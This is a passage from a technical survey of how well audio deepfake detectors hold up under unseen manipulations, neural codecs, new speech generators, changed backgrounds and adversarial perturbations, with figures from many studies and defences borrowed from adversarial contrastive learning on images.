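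If augmentations improve benchmark results because they resemble the benchmark's distortions, the gains should shrink on distortions unlike those in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new distortions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, a standard robustness benchmark. They set the severities so that an ordinary network had about the same error on both sets. All seven augmentation methods they tested on ImageNet images did worse on the new set, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lowered the error by 8.8 points on the old set but only 1.1 on the new one. The strongest method kept more than half of its advantage. Five other robust networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so it is unlikely that the methods did worse just because the new set was harder.

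Later image studies suggest that robustness declines gradually as test data move further from the training data. In *Control+Shift* (2024), accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the distance between the test images and the nearest training images, and augmentation slowed the decline without removing it. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) found that robustness also depends on whether an augmentation sometimes produces images very close to the original. Every augmentation method that did so improved overall robustness compared with training without augmentation, across varied distortions and optimised attacks. This is a reason to include mild settings as well as severe ones when augmenting audio.

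### Speech detectors tested on other distortions

Some of the evidence on speech doesn't fit a simple similarity account. Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025), in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, trained detectors on ASVspoof 5, in which only the test part contains audio compressed with codecs. They reported these equal error rates:

| Augmentation in training | EER on the test part |
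|---|---|
| None | 7.68% |
| Encodec, a neural codec | 7.58% |
| White noise, simulated rooms and RawBoost | 3.57% |
| The same, plus resampling to 8 kHz and back | 4.98% |

Encodec was the hardest codec in the test set, yet training on it hardly helped. Training with noise, room acoustics and RawBoost, which applies several kinds of filtering and noise to the waveform, halved the error without using a codec. A broad mixture of augmentations may occasionally produce audio close to the output of each of several codecs. That would fit the minimal sample distance explanation, but Lopez and colleagues did not measure distances. They think resampling was redundant because their detector already filtered out high frequencies. The next section covers whether training on one neural codec protects against another.

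A training method can also help by changing which cues the detector uses. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* trains its detector on each recording twice, once in its original form and once with a small change to its spectrogram between 4 and 8 kHz. The method computes this change in five steps, each moving the spectrogram in the direction that most increases the detector's loss. This is meant to stop the detector from depending on high-frequency flaws that ordinary processing destroys.

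The researchers then tested it on noise, speed changes and volume changes, which this training had not used. The table shows the results for the smaller of their two detectors.

| Training | EER, clean | EER, distorted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.19% | 3.57% | 2.38 points |
| High-frequency perturbation | 0.91% | 2.44% | 1.53 points |
| Augmentation with the test distortions | 2.33% | 4.68% | 2.35 points |

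The perturbation reduced the harm from very different distortions, so training on changes unlike the test distortions can help. The last row gives the figures for the unsuccessful augmentation from the previous section. Its settings may have caused the failure, so this result doesn't show that matching the test distortions is a bad strategy in general.

Competition results are harder to interpret. *RADAR Challenge 2026* gave teams a development set with changes such as added noise, fades and MP3 compression. The final set added AAC compression, narrower bandwidth, streaming-style dropouts and small speed changes, and used stronger settings for some of the earlier changes. The EER of the team that led on the development set rose from 1.27% to 5.67%. The eventual winner's rose from 4.63% to 5.10%, while another team's fell from 16.03% to 8.04%. The final set also introduced five more languages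 or regional varieties and mostly different speech generators, so these differences in EER can't be attributed to the new processing. Teams could also train on any public data outside the development set, so some may have already trained with AAC compression or speed changes.

### Leaving out whole families

A stricter design leaves out every manipulation of the same general kind. There is a precedent in medical imaging, where *MedMNIST-C* (2024) divided image distortions into digital artefacts, noise, blur, colour changes and changes specific to each type of scan, and tested on groups left out of training. For audio, *Proteus* (2026), a tool for testing detectors, sorts 35 manipulations into 11 categories. Combining related categories gives a more manageable list:

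| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Amplitude | Volume, fading, automatic gain control, limiting |
| Added sound | White noise, environmental noise, background music |
| Time and pitch | Stretching, resampling, pitch shifting |
| Reflections | Echo, room reverberation |
| Filtering and coding | Equalisation, band-pass filters, MP3, telephone codecs |
| Position and gaps | Time shifting, trimming, inserted silence, dropouts |

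Some manipulations belong to several families. Simulated internet calls, for example, often include gain control, so a designer who leaves out the amplitude family must leave them out too. The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Check the families by computing v(t) for each manipulation with an encoder that has trained on none of them. If a manipulation lies closer to another family than to its own, move it.
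2. For each family, train a contrastive detector and a plain-augmentation detector without it, from three starting points each. Train both kinds with all families as well, and one kind with no augmentation. With six families, this takes 45 training runs.
3. Use different noise recordings, rooms and microphones for training and testing. Araz and colleagues found that the published data for an earlier fingerprinting system had measurements of the same rooms or microphones on both sides.
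4. Choose the settings, such as the temperature or the weight of a loss, on a family that is neither in training nor in the final test. Mintun and colleagues recommend such a split because researchers can otherwise tune a method to the few distortions in a benchmark.
5. Manipulate real and fake recordings alike, keep the threshold from clean audio, and report the FAR and FRR separately.

The detectors trained on all families are necessary because some distortions stay difficult even with training, so a poor result on a new family may have little to do with the family being new. *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (Singh, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) included band-pass filters among its augmentations, yet its best system identified only 63% of band-pass-filtered music clips, compared with 100% of clips with reverberation.

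A designer can express how much robustness carries over as

T = (E_none − E_out) / (E_none − E_all)

where E is the error on the manipulated recordings after training with no augmentation, with the family left out, and with all families. T is 1 if leaving the family out costs nothing and 0 if the other families give no protection. Applied to the FARs of AASIST, reduced CLAD and full CLAD, the formula gives 82% for fading and 19% for volume, although a close relative remained in training each time. It gives no meaningful value for resampling, where even full CLAD did worse than AASIST.

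E_out, the error with the family left out, is better than T for ranking two training methods, because a method that gains little from training on a family also loses little when that family is missing. Plain augmentation with fades reached a FAR of 11.47%. If it reached 12% without them, its T would be 97%, well above CLAD's 82%, but it would still accept almost twice as many faded fakes as CLAD.

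## Testing against new codecs, recordings and speech generators

When Wu and colleagues left one manipulation out of CLAD's training, they changed little else. The speakers, studio recordings and speech generators all came from ASVspoof 2019. In practice, a single file may combine a codec, recording environment and speech generator that are all new to the detector. Abdullah and colleagues tested CLAD and six other published detectors under more realistic conditions.

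### CLAD on compressed speech from three datasets

The researchers built their test collection, ANC-Spoof, by passing every recording through seven neural codecs: BigCodec, DAC, Higgs Audio V2 Tokenizer, Mimi, SNAC, SpeechTokenizer and WavTokenizer. The originals come from ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild and Fake-or-Real (FoR), another collection of real and synthetic speech. The 158,713 originals and their compressed copies total 1,269,704 files. For comparison, the researchers also compressed the test recordings with MP3, AAC or Opus, chosen at random. They used each detector's published weights and compressed both real and fake speech.

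The table shows equal error rates for four of the detectors. XLS-R-SLS adds a small classifier to the pretrained encoder XLS-R, and this version of RawNet2 was trained with RawBoost augmentation.

| Detector | ASVspoof, original | ASVspoof, MP3/AAC/Opus at 12 kbit/s | ASVspoof, neural codecs | In-the-Wild, original | In-the-Wild, neural codecs | FoR, original | FoR, neural codecs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
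| AASIST | 0.83% | 13.13% | 7.54% | 43.02% | 38.33% | 44.13% | 24.13% |
| CLAD | 1.11% | 4.09% | 6.94% | 36.35% | 35.60% | 40.76% | 47.24% |
| RawNet2 with RawBoost | 3.81% | 4.42% | 9.28% | 37.48% | 35.94% | 38.95% | 45.67% |
| XLS-R-SLS | 0.24% | 7.33% | 6.21% | 7.46% | 25.43% | 10.16% | 38.57% |

CLAD does best against heavy conventional compression. At 12 kbit/s its error is less than a third of AASIST's, although none of its training manipulations was a codec. At 24 kbit/s both detectors have an error of 2.3%, and at higher bitrates AASIST is slightly better. RawNet2 with RawBoost, which uses no contrastive loss, loses only 0.6 percentage points at 12 kbit/s, less than CLAD. Varied augmentation may therefore be enough to explain CLAD's result, though CLAD's network and RawNet2 differ too much for a firm comparison.

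CLAD does only slightly better than AASIST against neural codecs. It beats AASIST on six of the seven, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and loses narrowly on DAC. Training an encoder to ignore volume changes, fades and noise evidently does not train it to ignore neural codecs.

The other two datasets are less useful for judging the effect of codecs, because AASIST and CLAD barely work on them even before compression. Random guessing would give an EER of 50%. AASIST's error on FoR falls when the recordings are compressed, to 24.1% with neural codecs and to 15.5% with conventional ones at 48 kbit/s. Abdullah and colleagues don't explain this. AASIST's large lead over CLAD on compressed FoR doesn't show that it is invariant to compression, because compression changed its scores a great deal.

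### Training on one codec and testing on the others

Abdullah and colleagues then trained their own detector, PCL-NET, with a consistency loss to make it insensitive to codecs. They fine-tuned XLS-R and compared each recording with its compressed copy using the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences). The gradient of this distance is equally large for each entry whether the difference is 0.5 or 0.005, while the gradient of a squared distance shrinks with the difference.

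They chose this loss over a contrastive one because it requires the two representations to match point by point and needs no negatives. That preference is reasonable given the false negatives in CLAD's queue, but they did not train a contrastive version for comparison.

A separate version of PCL-NET was trained on ASVspoof 2019 for each codec, using only that codec. The table gives each version's average result on the six codecs it was not trained on, with the change from a baseline trained without codecs in brackets. The baseline's error on uncompressed In-the-Wild recordings was 8.28%.

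| Codec in training | In-the-Wild, uncompressed | In-the-Wild, six other codecs | FoR, six other codecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodec | 9.29% | 19.5% (−4.0) | 31.7% (−12.0) |
| DAC | 8.50% | 25.1% (−0.9) | 42.1% (−3.1) |
| Higgs Audio V2 | 7.28% | 20.4% (−4.5) | 30.1% (−10.6) |
| Mimi | 7.54% | 22.7% (−2.8) | 39.7% (−3.8) |
| SNAC | 14.74% | 22.7% (+1.4) | 21.7% (−17.0) |
| SpeechTokenizer | 7.76% | 19.2% (−4.1) | 31.0% (−10.8) |
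| WavTokenizer | 21.92% | 23.2% (+2.9) | 22.2% (−17.8) |

Training on one neural codec protects against others, at least on FoR, but how much depends on the codec used in training. Part of the gain is a general improvement, because the error on uncompressed FoR recordings also fell, from 11.4% to between 5.5% and 8.8%. Judging by the baseline's errors, SNAC distorts speech more than DAC does. Training on SNAC lowers the error on DAC-compressed FoR recordings from 22.5% to 12.4%, while training on DAC itself lowers it only to 17.3%. Training on DAC also hardly helps against SNAC, where the error falls from 61.3% to 58.7%.

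However, the harsh codecs SNAC and WavTokenizer, which help most on FoR, make the detector much worse on uncompressed In-the-Wild speech. Higgs Audio V2 and SpeechTokenizer improve the results on both datasets. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that training on codecs designed for compression helps the detector more than training on those designed for speech generation, but their figures don't fit this conclusion well. SpeechTokenizer helps about as much as BigCodec, and the compression codec DAC helps least.

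Training on all seven codecs at once gives the most uneven result:

| | Baseline | All seven codecs |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, uncompressed | 0.34% | 1.13% |
| ASVspoof 2019, neural codecs | 6.92% | 5.15% |
| In-the-Wild, uncompressed | 8.28% | 18.04% |
| In-the-Wild, neural codecs | 23.53% | 23.44% |
| FoR, uncompressed | 11.35% | 2.24% |
| FoR, neural codecs | 41.93% | 9.82% |

Averaged over the three datasets, the detector's error under neural codecs falls from 24.1% to 12.8%, but about 94% of that drop comes from FoR, the smallest test set. On In-the-Wild, the error on compressed speech doesn't change. The gap between compressed and uncompressed speech shrinks from 15.3 points to 5.4 only because the detector gets worse on uncompressed speech, so the smaller gap isn't evidence of invariance.

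These results also can't isolate the effect of the consistency loss, because PCL-NET had compressed recordings to learn from and the baseline trained only on uncompressed audio. Training PCL-NET on the same recordings without the consistency loss would show how much the loss contributes.

Evidence from conventional codecs suggests that such a version could do well. In *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated calls with six speech codecs and up to 20% packet loss. Compression alone raised the EER of three existing detectors by 5.3 points on average. After the researchers used an ordinary classification loss to retrain the detectors on speech processed in the same ways, error rates stayed nearly constant across all conditions. However, the training and test codecs were the same.

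In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) gave a simple classifier 36 acoustic measurements and tested it on the telephone task of ASVspoof 2021. Its EER varied by 13.1 points across the seven transmission conditions. Training with four codecs reduced the variation to about 2 points, but three of the four were also in the test, so Sukhdeve et al. count this only as robustness to familiar codecs.

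Sukhdeve and colleagues also got stable results from four measurements of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. A classifier using only these measurements, with no training on codecs, had an EER between 21.6% and 25.0% in every condition, while AASIST's ranged from 23.7% to 46.7%. The formant classifier is far too inaccurate to use alone, but it shows that the choice of features can give a detector some stability. They caution that the stability may come partly from the software that tracks the formants.

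### When real and fake speech share a decoder

Codec-based speech generators and ordinary compression can use the same decoder, so its traces may appear in both fake and real speech. If an encoder learns to ignore these traces, a detector that uses it is less likely to reject a real caller whose speech was compressed, but it also loses a clue that speech is fake. The detector then has to rely on any flaws the generator left in the codes, such as unnatural rhythm.

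Detectors that treat codec traces as a sign of fake speech can fail on compressed recordings. Three of the seven detectors in the ANC-Spoof test were trained on real speech that had been passed through a codec and labelled fake, to imitate the output of codec-based generators. The strongest, XLS-R-2B, had an EER of 3.7% on CodecFake+, a collection of fakes from such generators, but its error on FoR rose from 1.0% to 51.2% after neural compression. PCL-NET trained on all codecs did better on compressed FoR, at 9.8%, but worse on CodecFake+, at 31.3%. Its baseline had an error of 21.8% on CodecFake+, so training for invariance made those fakes harder to detect. On a second collection of codec-generated fakes, however, the same training reduced the error from 29.4% to 23.1%.

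Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) created that second collection for *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* and used it to study the labels directly. Their detector combined XLS-R with AASIST. During training, they replaced half of the real recordings with versions passed through one codec, and labelled these versions either real or fake. In the table, the first column of results compares fakes from six codec-based generators with uncompressed real speech, and the second compares them with compressed real speech. The last column compares uncompressed real speech with fakes from only the generator that uses the training codec, and gives the error before codec training in brackets.

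| Codec and label in training | Uncompressed real speech | Compressed real speech | Generator with the same codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 10.67% | 22.06% | |
| EnCodec, real | 10.97% | 14.96% | 2.67% (2.75%) |
| Mimi, real | 8.67% | 11.29% | 14.25% (7.50%) |
| DAC, real | 7.86% | 13.37% | 3.08% (5.50%) |
| XCodec2, real | 12.68% | 21.73% | 30.93% (23.75%) |
| EnCodec, fake | 12.43% | 27.43% | 1.67% (2.75%) |
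| Mimi, fake | 11.50% | 26.97% | 6.17% (7.50%) |
| DAC, fake | 15.98% | 30.60% | 10.33% (5.50%) |
| XCodec2, fake | 11.25% | 21.33% | 20.50% (23.75%) |

The conflict hardly appears for EnCodec and DAC. Labelling their output as real greatly reduced the errors on compressed speech, and the detector still caught fakes from the generators that use them. Training included fakes from those generators, so the detector could learn to separate a codec's traces from the generator's. But labelling Mimi's output as real nearly doubled the error on fakes from the generator that uses it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Mimi, a codec designed mainly for speech generation, discards the same information as a generator does and so makes real speech resemble a fake. Labelling XCodec2's output as real also made fakes from its generator harder to detect, but training had included none of those fakes.

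Labelling the codec's output as fake was usually the worse choice. It raised errors on compressed speech for every codec except XCodec2, and with DAC it also made codec-based fakes harder to detect. DAC preserves so much of a real recording that labelling its output as fake probably made the detector more likely to classify real speech in general as fake. *AUDDT* also warns that training on resynthesised speech labelled as fake will increase false alarms when real speech passes through harmless neural processing.

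*Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests to separate compression's effect on real speech from its effect on fakes, which an ordinary EER on compressed speech combines. The first test compares compressed real speech with uncompressed fakes, and the second compares uncompressed real speech with compressed fakes. At low bitrates, DAC and EnCodec caused high errors in the first test and low errors in the second, because they made both real and fake speech sound fake to the detector, AASIST. X-Codec did the reverse. It left real speech fairly recognisable but hid signs of forgery in the fakes, which makes it more useful to an attacker.

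When DAC compressed both real and fake speech to 0.5 kbit/s, AASIST's EER was 63.5%. An EER above 50% means that the detector tended to score real speech as more likely to be fake than the fake speech. Kim and colleagues reduced the EER to 13.7% without changing the detector. They added small layers to DAC, about 1.75% of its size, and trained them so that AASIST could still classify the rebuilt speech. The EER of RawNet2, which was not used in the training, also fell, from 25.7% to 13.2%. This could help honest users if a calling service adopted the modified codec, but an attacker who processes a fake before sending it can still choose another codec.

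### Speech from new generators

Making an encoder invariant to a codec or a fade does not directly protect it against speech from a new generator. Two recent detectors use contrastive loss terms to address this problem, but neither forms its pairs the way CLAD does.

HierCon, by Liang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *HierCon*, combines information from all 24 layers of XLS-R. Its contrastive term uses the labels. For each recording in a batch, the program calculates the average cosine similarity s⁺ to recordings of the same class and s⁻ to recordings of the other class. The loss is

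max(0, m + s⁻ − s⁺)

where m is a margin. With m = 0.5, s⁺ = 0.8 and s⁻ = 0.4, the loss is 0.1, and it reaches zero once the two averages are at least 0.5 apart. Training adds a tenth of this loss to the classification loss.

The detector trained on ASVspoof 2019. Its tests included the deepfake task of ASVspoof 2021, which covers more than 100 ways of generating speech, and In-the-Wild. The results are averages over three runs:

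| Detector | 2021 telephone task | 2021 deepfake task | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| HierCon without the contrastive term | 2.97% | 2.13% | 8.81% |
| HierCon | 2.46% | 1.93% | 6.87% |

The contrastive term accounts for nearly all of HierCon's advantage on In-the-Wild, where the earlier XLS-R-SLS reached 8.87%. The term never compares two versions of one recording, so the gain can't come from the kind of invariance to manipulation that CLAD uses, and more likely comes from better separation of the two classes. Each batch held only 16 recordings. If the program drew them at random from a training set that is one-tenth real, about half the batches contained at most one real recording, so the term had few pairs of real recordings to pull together.

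*SONAR* (Hidekel, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2025) forms each pair from a single recording. One copy of XLS-R processes the recording, and another processes what remains after 30 short learned filters have removed the low frequencies. Training makes the two outputs similar if the recording is real and different if it is fake. The idea comes from a measurement on real speech, where energy between 7 and 8 kHz has a correlation of about 0.6 with energy below 4 kHz. In fakes, the correlation drops towards zero or below.

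The program compares the outputs by converting each into a probability distribution at every moment and calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence J, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The loss is J for a real recording and 1 − J for a fake. For the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), J is 0.53, so the loss is 0.53 for a real recording and 0.47 for a fake.

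Without this loss, SONAR's error on In-the-Wild was 8.5%. With it, the error averaged 6.8% over three runs and was 6.0% in the best run. The improvement is therefore 1.7 points if the average is the fair comparison, or 2.5 if the best run is. The loss seems to help much less without the filters. When Hidekel and colleagues removed them, the error was 8.4% with the loss and 8.9% without it. All these versions have two encoders, so the gain doesn't come from a larger network.

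SONAR also withstood DAC, a codec absent from its training, which raised its error on the In-the-Wild recordings only from 6.0% to 8.6%. But DAC is one of the milder codecs in the ANC-Spoof test. On the same dataset, it raised the error of PCL-NET's baseline from 8.3% to 8.7%, while SNAC raised it to 36.9% and WavTokenizer to 43.3%. SONAR's reliance on high frequencies is a weakness on ordinary telephone lines, which remove them. Its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers narrowed the bandwidth.

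### New backgrounds

In-the-Wild changes the generators, speakers and recording conditions all at once, so a high error on it can't be traced to any one of these changes. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) isolates the effect of the background. Its task is to recognise sounds such as coughing, not to detect fakes, but a fake detector could also use the background as a shortcut.

Each recording mixes a sound with unrelated backgrounds that are 8 decibels quieter. A program gets five labelled examples of each class and has to classify new recordings. In the matched test, each class has the same backgrounds in the examples and the new recordings. In the shifted test, backgrounds from one class may appear with another, so a program that relies on them makes mistakes.

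| Encoder and training | Matched backgrounds | Shifted backgrounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 71.9% | 61.2% | 10.8 points |
| Small network, added contrastive loss | 76.3% | 67.6% | 8.7 points |
| Small network, SimCLR | 59.6% | 53.7% | 5.9 points |
| CLAP, large contrastive encoder | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8.3 points |
| AST, large encoder trained with labels | 95.9% | 87.4% | 8.5 points |

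The figures are accuracies, and all five encoders classify a recording by its distance to the average of each class's examples. Adding a contrastive loss improved accuracy in both tests and slightly narrowed the gap between them. SimCLR has the smallest gap but is the least accurate in both tests. Contrastive pretraining did not visibly protect the large encoders, as CLAP lost about as much accuracy as AST.

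The choice of classifier made more difference than the choice of encoder. With CLAP, a method that compares all the new recordings with one another before labelling them lost only 1.8 points. A detector that has to judge one call at a time can't use this method. Abu Ayoub and colleagues trace the problem to the length of the encoder's vectors, which backgrounds mostly shortened without changing their direction much. This could matter for CLAD, which gives real speech short vectors and fakes long ones. If a background shortened a fake's vector, the fake would look more real. CLAD trains with added noise partly to prevent this, but the experiment didn't test CLAD or any other detector.

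### Large-scale pretraining as a rival explanation

HierCon, SONAR and PCL-NET all start from XLS-R, an encoder pretrained on speech in 128 languages, which may explain much of their success. On In-the-Wild, the published AASIST detector has an EER of 43.0%. In a comparison by Hidekel and colleagues, an AASIST classifier on top of XLS-R reaches 10.5%. RawBoost augmentation contributed to that drop of more than 30 points. The contrastive terms in HierCon and SONAR lower the EER by only about two more points.

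In a broader test, Li and colleagues found that detectors built on large pretrained encoders were generally more robust than conventional ones. They compared five of each under 18 kinds of corruption, most of which left the speech at an acceptable quality by an automatic measure. The pretrained detectors did especially well in noise, where Wave2Vec2BERT kept the lowest error even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. Among Whisper encoders, accuracy on corrupted speech rose with model size, with diminishing returns. The researchers attribute the pretrained detectors' advantage to the variety of audio in pretraining.

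The pretrained encoders' advantage had clear exceptions. An echo delayed by only 0.1 seconds reduced Wave2Vec2's accuracy to 55.8% and HuBERT's to 82.3%, while AASIST and other conventional detectors remained accurate. Removing low frequencies sharply reduced the accuracy of several pretrained encoders, and Wave2Vec2BERT did worse than AASIST on speech with automatic pitch correction. Neural codecs reduced accuracy in both groups. All the speech came from one dataset, WaveFake, whose fakes imitate a single reader, so the test also can't show whether the advantage holds for new speakers or generators.

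Augmentation can also improve a pretrained model further. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Wave2Vec2BERT with pitch shifting, time stretching, Opus and the neural codec EnCodec, which further improved its accuracy on corrupted speech. They present this as better robustness to unseen distortions, but the largest gains were on compression, and two of the four training distortions were codecs.

Pretraining overlaps with contrastive learning, because XLS-R itself learned with a contrastive loss, by picking out the correct representation of a hidden moment of speech from among false ones (negatives). HuBERT, which learned to predict categories for hidden moments, and Whisper, which learned to transcribe speech, also did well in many of these tests. The amount and variety of speech in pretraining therefore seem to matter more than the use of negatives.

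Even so, pretraining doesn't solve the problem of new codec-based fakes. In *What Survives the Codec Shift*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) took four detectors built on pretrained encoders, retrained them on fakes from six codecs, and tested them on fakes from DAC, a codec left out of that training. The detectors' EERs ranged from 15.7% to 28.2%. With the threshold fixed in advance on familiar data, as it would be in use, they missed 70% to 79% of the fakes.

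The most useful additional evidence came from the sound left after a music separation program removed the voice from each recording. A second program summarised this sound in 127 numbers. Adding these numbers to an XLS-R detector cut the share of DAC fakes it missed from 68.7% to 27.9%, without any new codecs in training. The remaining sound contains background noise, faint traces of speech and artefacts of the separation, and Xu, Li and Zhang do not establish which of these helps the detector identify fakes.

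## Testing against perturbations optimised to fool the detector

The tests so far did not include perturbations that an attacker optimises to fool the detector. A detector that withstands thousands of random perturbations can still fail against a single optimised one.

### Average and worst case

Contrastive training reduces an average over randomly drawn manipulations t and t′:

average over x, t, t′ of ‖f(t(x)) − f(t′(x))‖²

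Withstanding an optimised attack requires a small value of a different quantity:

average over x of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ]

Here δ is any perturbation that changes no sample by more than ε. If the maximum is small, every random perturbation within this limit is harmless, but a test in which random perturbations are harmless does not show that the maximum is small.

An encoder's output can change little on average under random perturbations but greatly under the worst one. Suppose each recording has only two samples, so it is a point on a plane, and a perturbation can shift each sample by up to ε = 0.1. The encoder outputs (1, 0) everywhere except inside small squares, where it outputs (−1, 0). The squares have sides of 0.01 and form a grid with a spacing of 0.1, so they cover 1% of the plane. A random shift takes a point outside the squares into one of them 1% of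 the time. The squared distance between the outputs before and after the shift is then 4, so the average is 0.04, equivalent to an average cosine similarity of 0.98. But every point outside the squares can be shifted into one, so the maximum squared distance is 4, the largest possible for unit vectors.

In a long recording, an optimised perturbation can move a detector's score much further than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 64,600 samples, with weights of equal size. If a perturbation raises or lowers each sample by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about √64,600 ≈ 254 times the effect of changing one sample. If the changes are instead chosen to all push the score in the same direction, it moves by 64,600 times that effect. Adding random noise in training therefore reveals little about the worst perturbation of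 the same size.

The gap exists even among the manipulations used in training. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ArCL*, analysed points on a plane whose class depends only on the first coordinate, with an augmentation that multiplies the second by a random number. They proved that an encoder can make the average distance between augmented copies of a point arbitrarily small while its classification error still differs by a fixed amount between two multipliers. An encoder can do badly on a rarely drawn transformation without raising the average distance much. Their remedy is to pull together the two copies farthest apart. This covers the worst manipulation in the training set, but not an arbitrary δ.

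An attacker can also search among ordinary manipulations. Resemble AI's *Proteus* automates this search against the company's production detector. It found chains of these manipulations that reliably reversed the detector's classification while keeping the words intelligible and the speaker recognisable. The company uses these chains to retrain the detector.

### Putting the worst perturbation into the positive pair

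Adversarial training fits a network to inputs that an optimiser has perturbed to raise the loss. It normally needs labels, because the optimiser looks for a wrong classification. Adversarial contrastive learning replaces the classification loss with a contrastive one, such as InfoNCE:

minimise over f the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(t(x) + δ, t′(x)) ]

The optimiser looks for the perturbation that makes a copy hardest to match, and the encoder then learns to match it anyway.

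Researchers developed the method on images, mostly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They usually let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduced RoCL, which adds the perturbed copy to the query's positives. In the paper's tests, an encoder trained with SimCLR, an ordinary contrastive method, classified 91.3% of clean images correctly but only 0.6% of attacked ones. Supervised contrastive training reached 0.1% on attacked images. RoCL reached 40.3% but lowered clean accuracy to 83.7%.

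The perturbation can go in several places. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, compared three arrangements for their method, ACL, and fine-tuned each network adversarially afterwards:

| Pretraining | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 49.4% |
| SimCLR | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| Both copies perturbed | 78.7% | 50.1% |
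| One copy perturbed | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| One ordinary pair and one perturbed pair | 82.2% | 52.8% |

The last arrangement only works well if ordinary and perturbed images have separate batch-normalisation layers. With shared layers, accuracy on attacked images fell to 40.1%. When Jiang and colleagues froze the encoder after pretraining and fitted an ordinary linear classifier, accuracy on attacked images was 30.3% with the layers for perturbed images and 0.2% with the layers for ordinary ones. AASIST also contains batch normalisation, so anyone adapting ACL to speech would have to account for both effects.

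*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvCL, which also changes which image is perturbed. RoCL and ACL perturb an image after cropping and recolouring it, whereas an attacker perturbs the whole image. AdvCL keeps two augmented copies and adds a perturbed version of the unaltered image as a third. This raised accuracy under attack to 50.2%, from 43.5% when the augmented copies were perturbed instead. AdvCL also adds a copy containing only fine detail, and a classification loss with labels obtained by clustering.

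Measured robustness depends on how well the attacker searches, so a model that withstands a weak attack may still fail under a stronger one. Fan and colleagues measured RoCL's accuracy at 39.5% under a standard iterative attack but 28.4% under Auto-Attack, a stronger combination of attacks. ACL's accuracy fell by less than four percentage points between the same two attacks.

### Strong augmentation and fine-tuning

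The heavy augmentation that contrastive learning relies on harms robustness. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) identified two reasons in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. Heavily augmented images differ so much from test images that robustness learned on them carries over poorly. Cropping can also make images from different classes almost identical, so the encoder learns to match perturbed images across classes. Mild augmentation avoids both problems but produces a poorer representation.

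No fixed augmentation strength resolved the conflict, and the best reached 41.8% accuracy under Auto-Attack. DynACL reached 45.0% by starting with strong augmentation and weakening it in steps, while giving the perturbed pairs more weight. DynACL++ then briefly trains the network to classify perturbed images, using clusters as labels. The table compares the methods under Auto-Attack. The first two columns give results for a frozen encoder with an ordinary linear classifier, and the last gives results for a whole network fine-tuned adversarially.

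| Pretraining | Clean, frozen | Attacked, frozen | Attacked, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with labels | 84.4% | 46.2% | 49.0% |
| RoCL | 77.9% | 26.1% | 45.0% |
| ACL | 79.3% | 37.6% | 49.5% |
| AdvCL | 73.2% | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| DynACL | 77.4% | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| DynACL++ | 79.8% | 46.5% | 50.3% |

Adversarial fine-tuning narrows the spread from 20 points to less than 6, so the choice of pretraining matters much less when the designer can use it. Fan and colleagues did not test ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network because, citing earlier work, they considered it unable to preserve robustness. Keeping the encoder frozen is safer, and the classifier can still train on attacked examples. In the RoCL experiments, training the classifier this way raised accuracy under attack from 40.3% to 47.7% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

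Part of the weakness may come from the contrastive loss itself. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) found contrastive encoders more sensitive to perturbations than networks trained with labels. They attribute this mainly to uniformity, the even spread of representations over the sphere that prevents collapse. They reduced the gap between the two kinds of training by up to 68%. At the attack strength used for RoCL, though, both kinds of network failed almost completely without adversarial training.

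When applied to fake speech, these methods could also waste much of their training on perturbations that would not help an attacker. In CLAD's queue, about 90% of a fake query's negatives are other fakes, so a perturbation can raise the contrastive loss by making one fake resemble another. But an attacker needs the fake to resemble real speech. Using labels to choose the perturbation, or taking negatives only from the other class, would avoid this problem.

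A perturbation computed for a recording that a strong fade has left half silent may have little relevance to the same speech at full volume. AdvCL solves this by perturbing the original, an approach that is easy to copy. Weakening the manipulations over time, as DynACL does, is riskier because the detector might lose some of its invariance to fades and noise.

### Optimised attacks on speech detectors

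Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested twelve detectors on five datasets. Six take the waveform as input and six take spectrograms. One of the spectrogram detectors, CORE, comes from research on faked faces. It is the most similar to the detectors in the previous sections because it uses a consistency loss between augmented copies.

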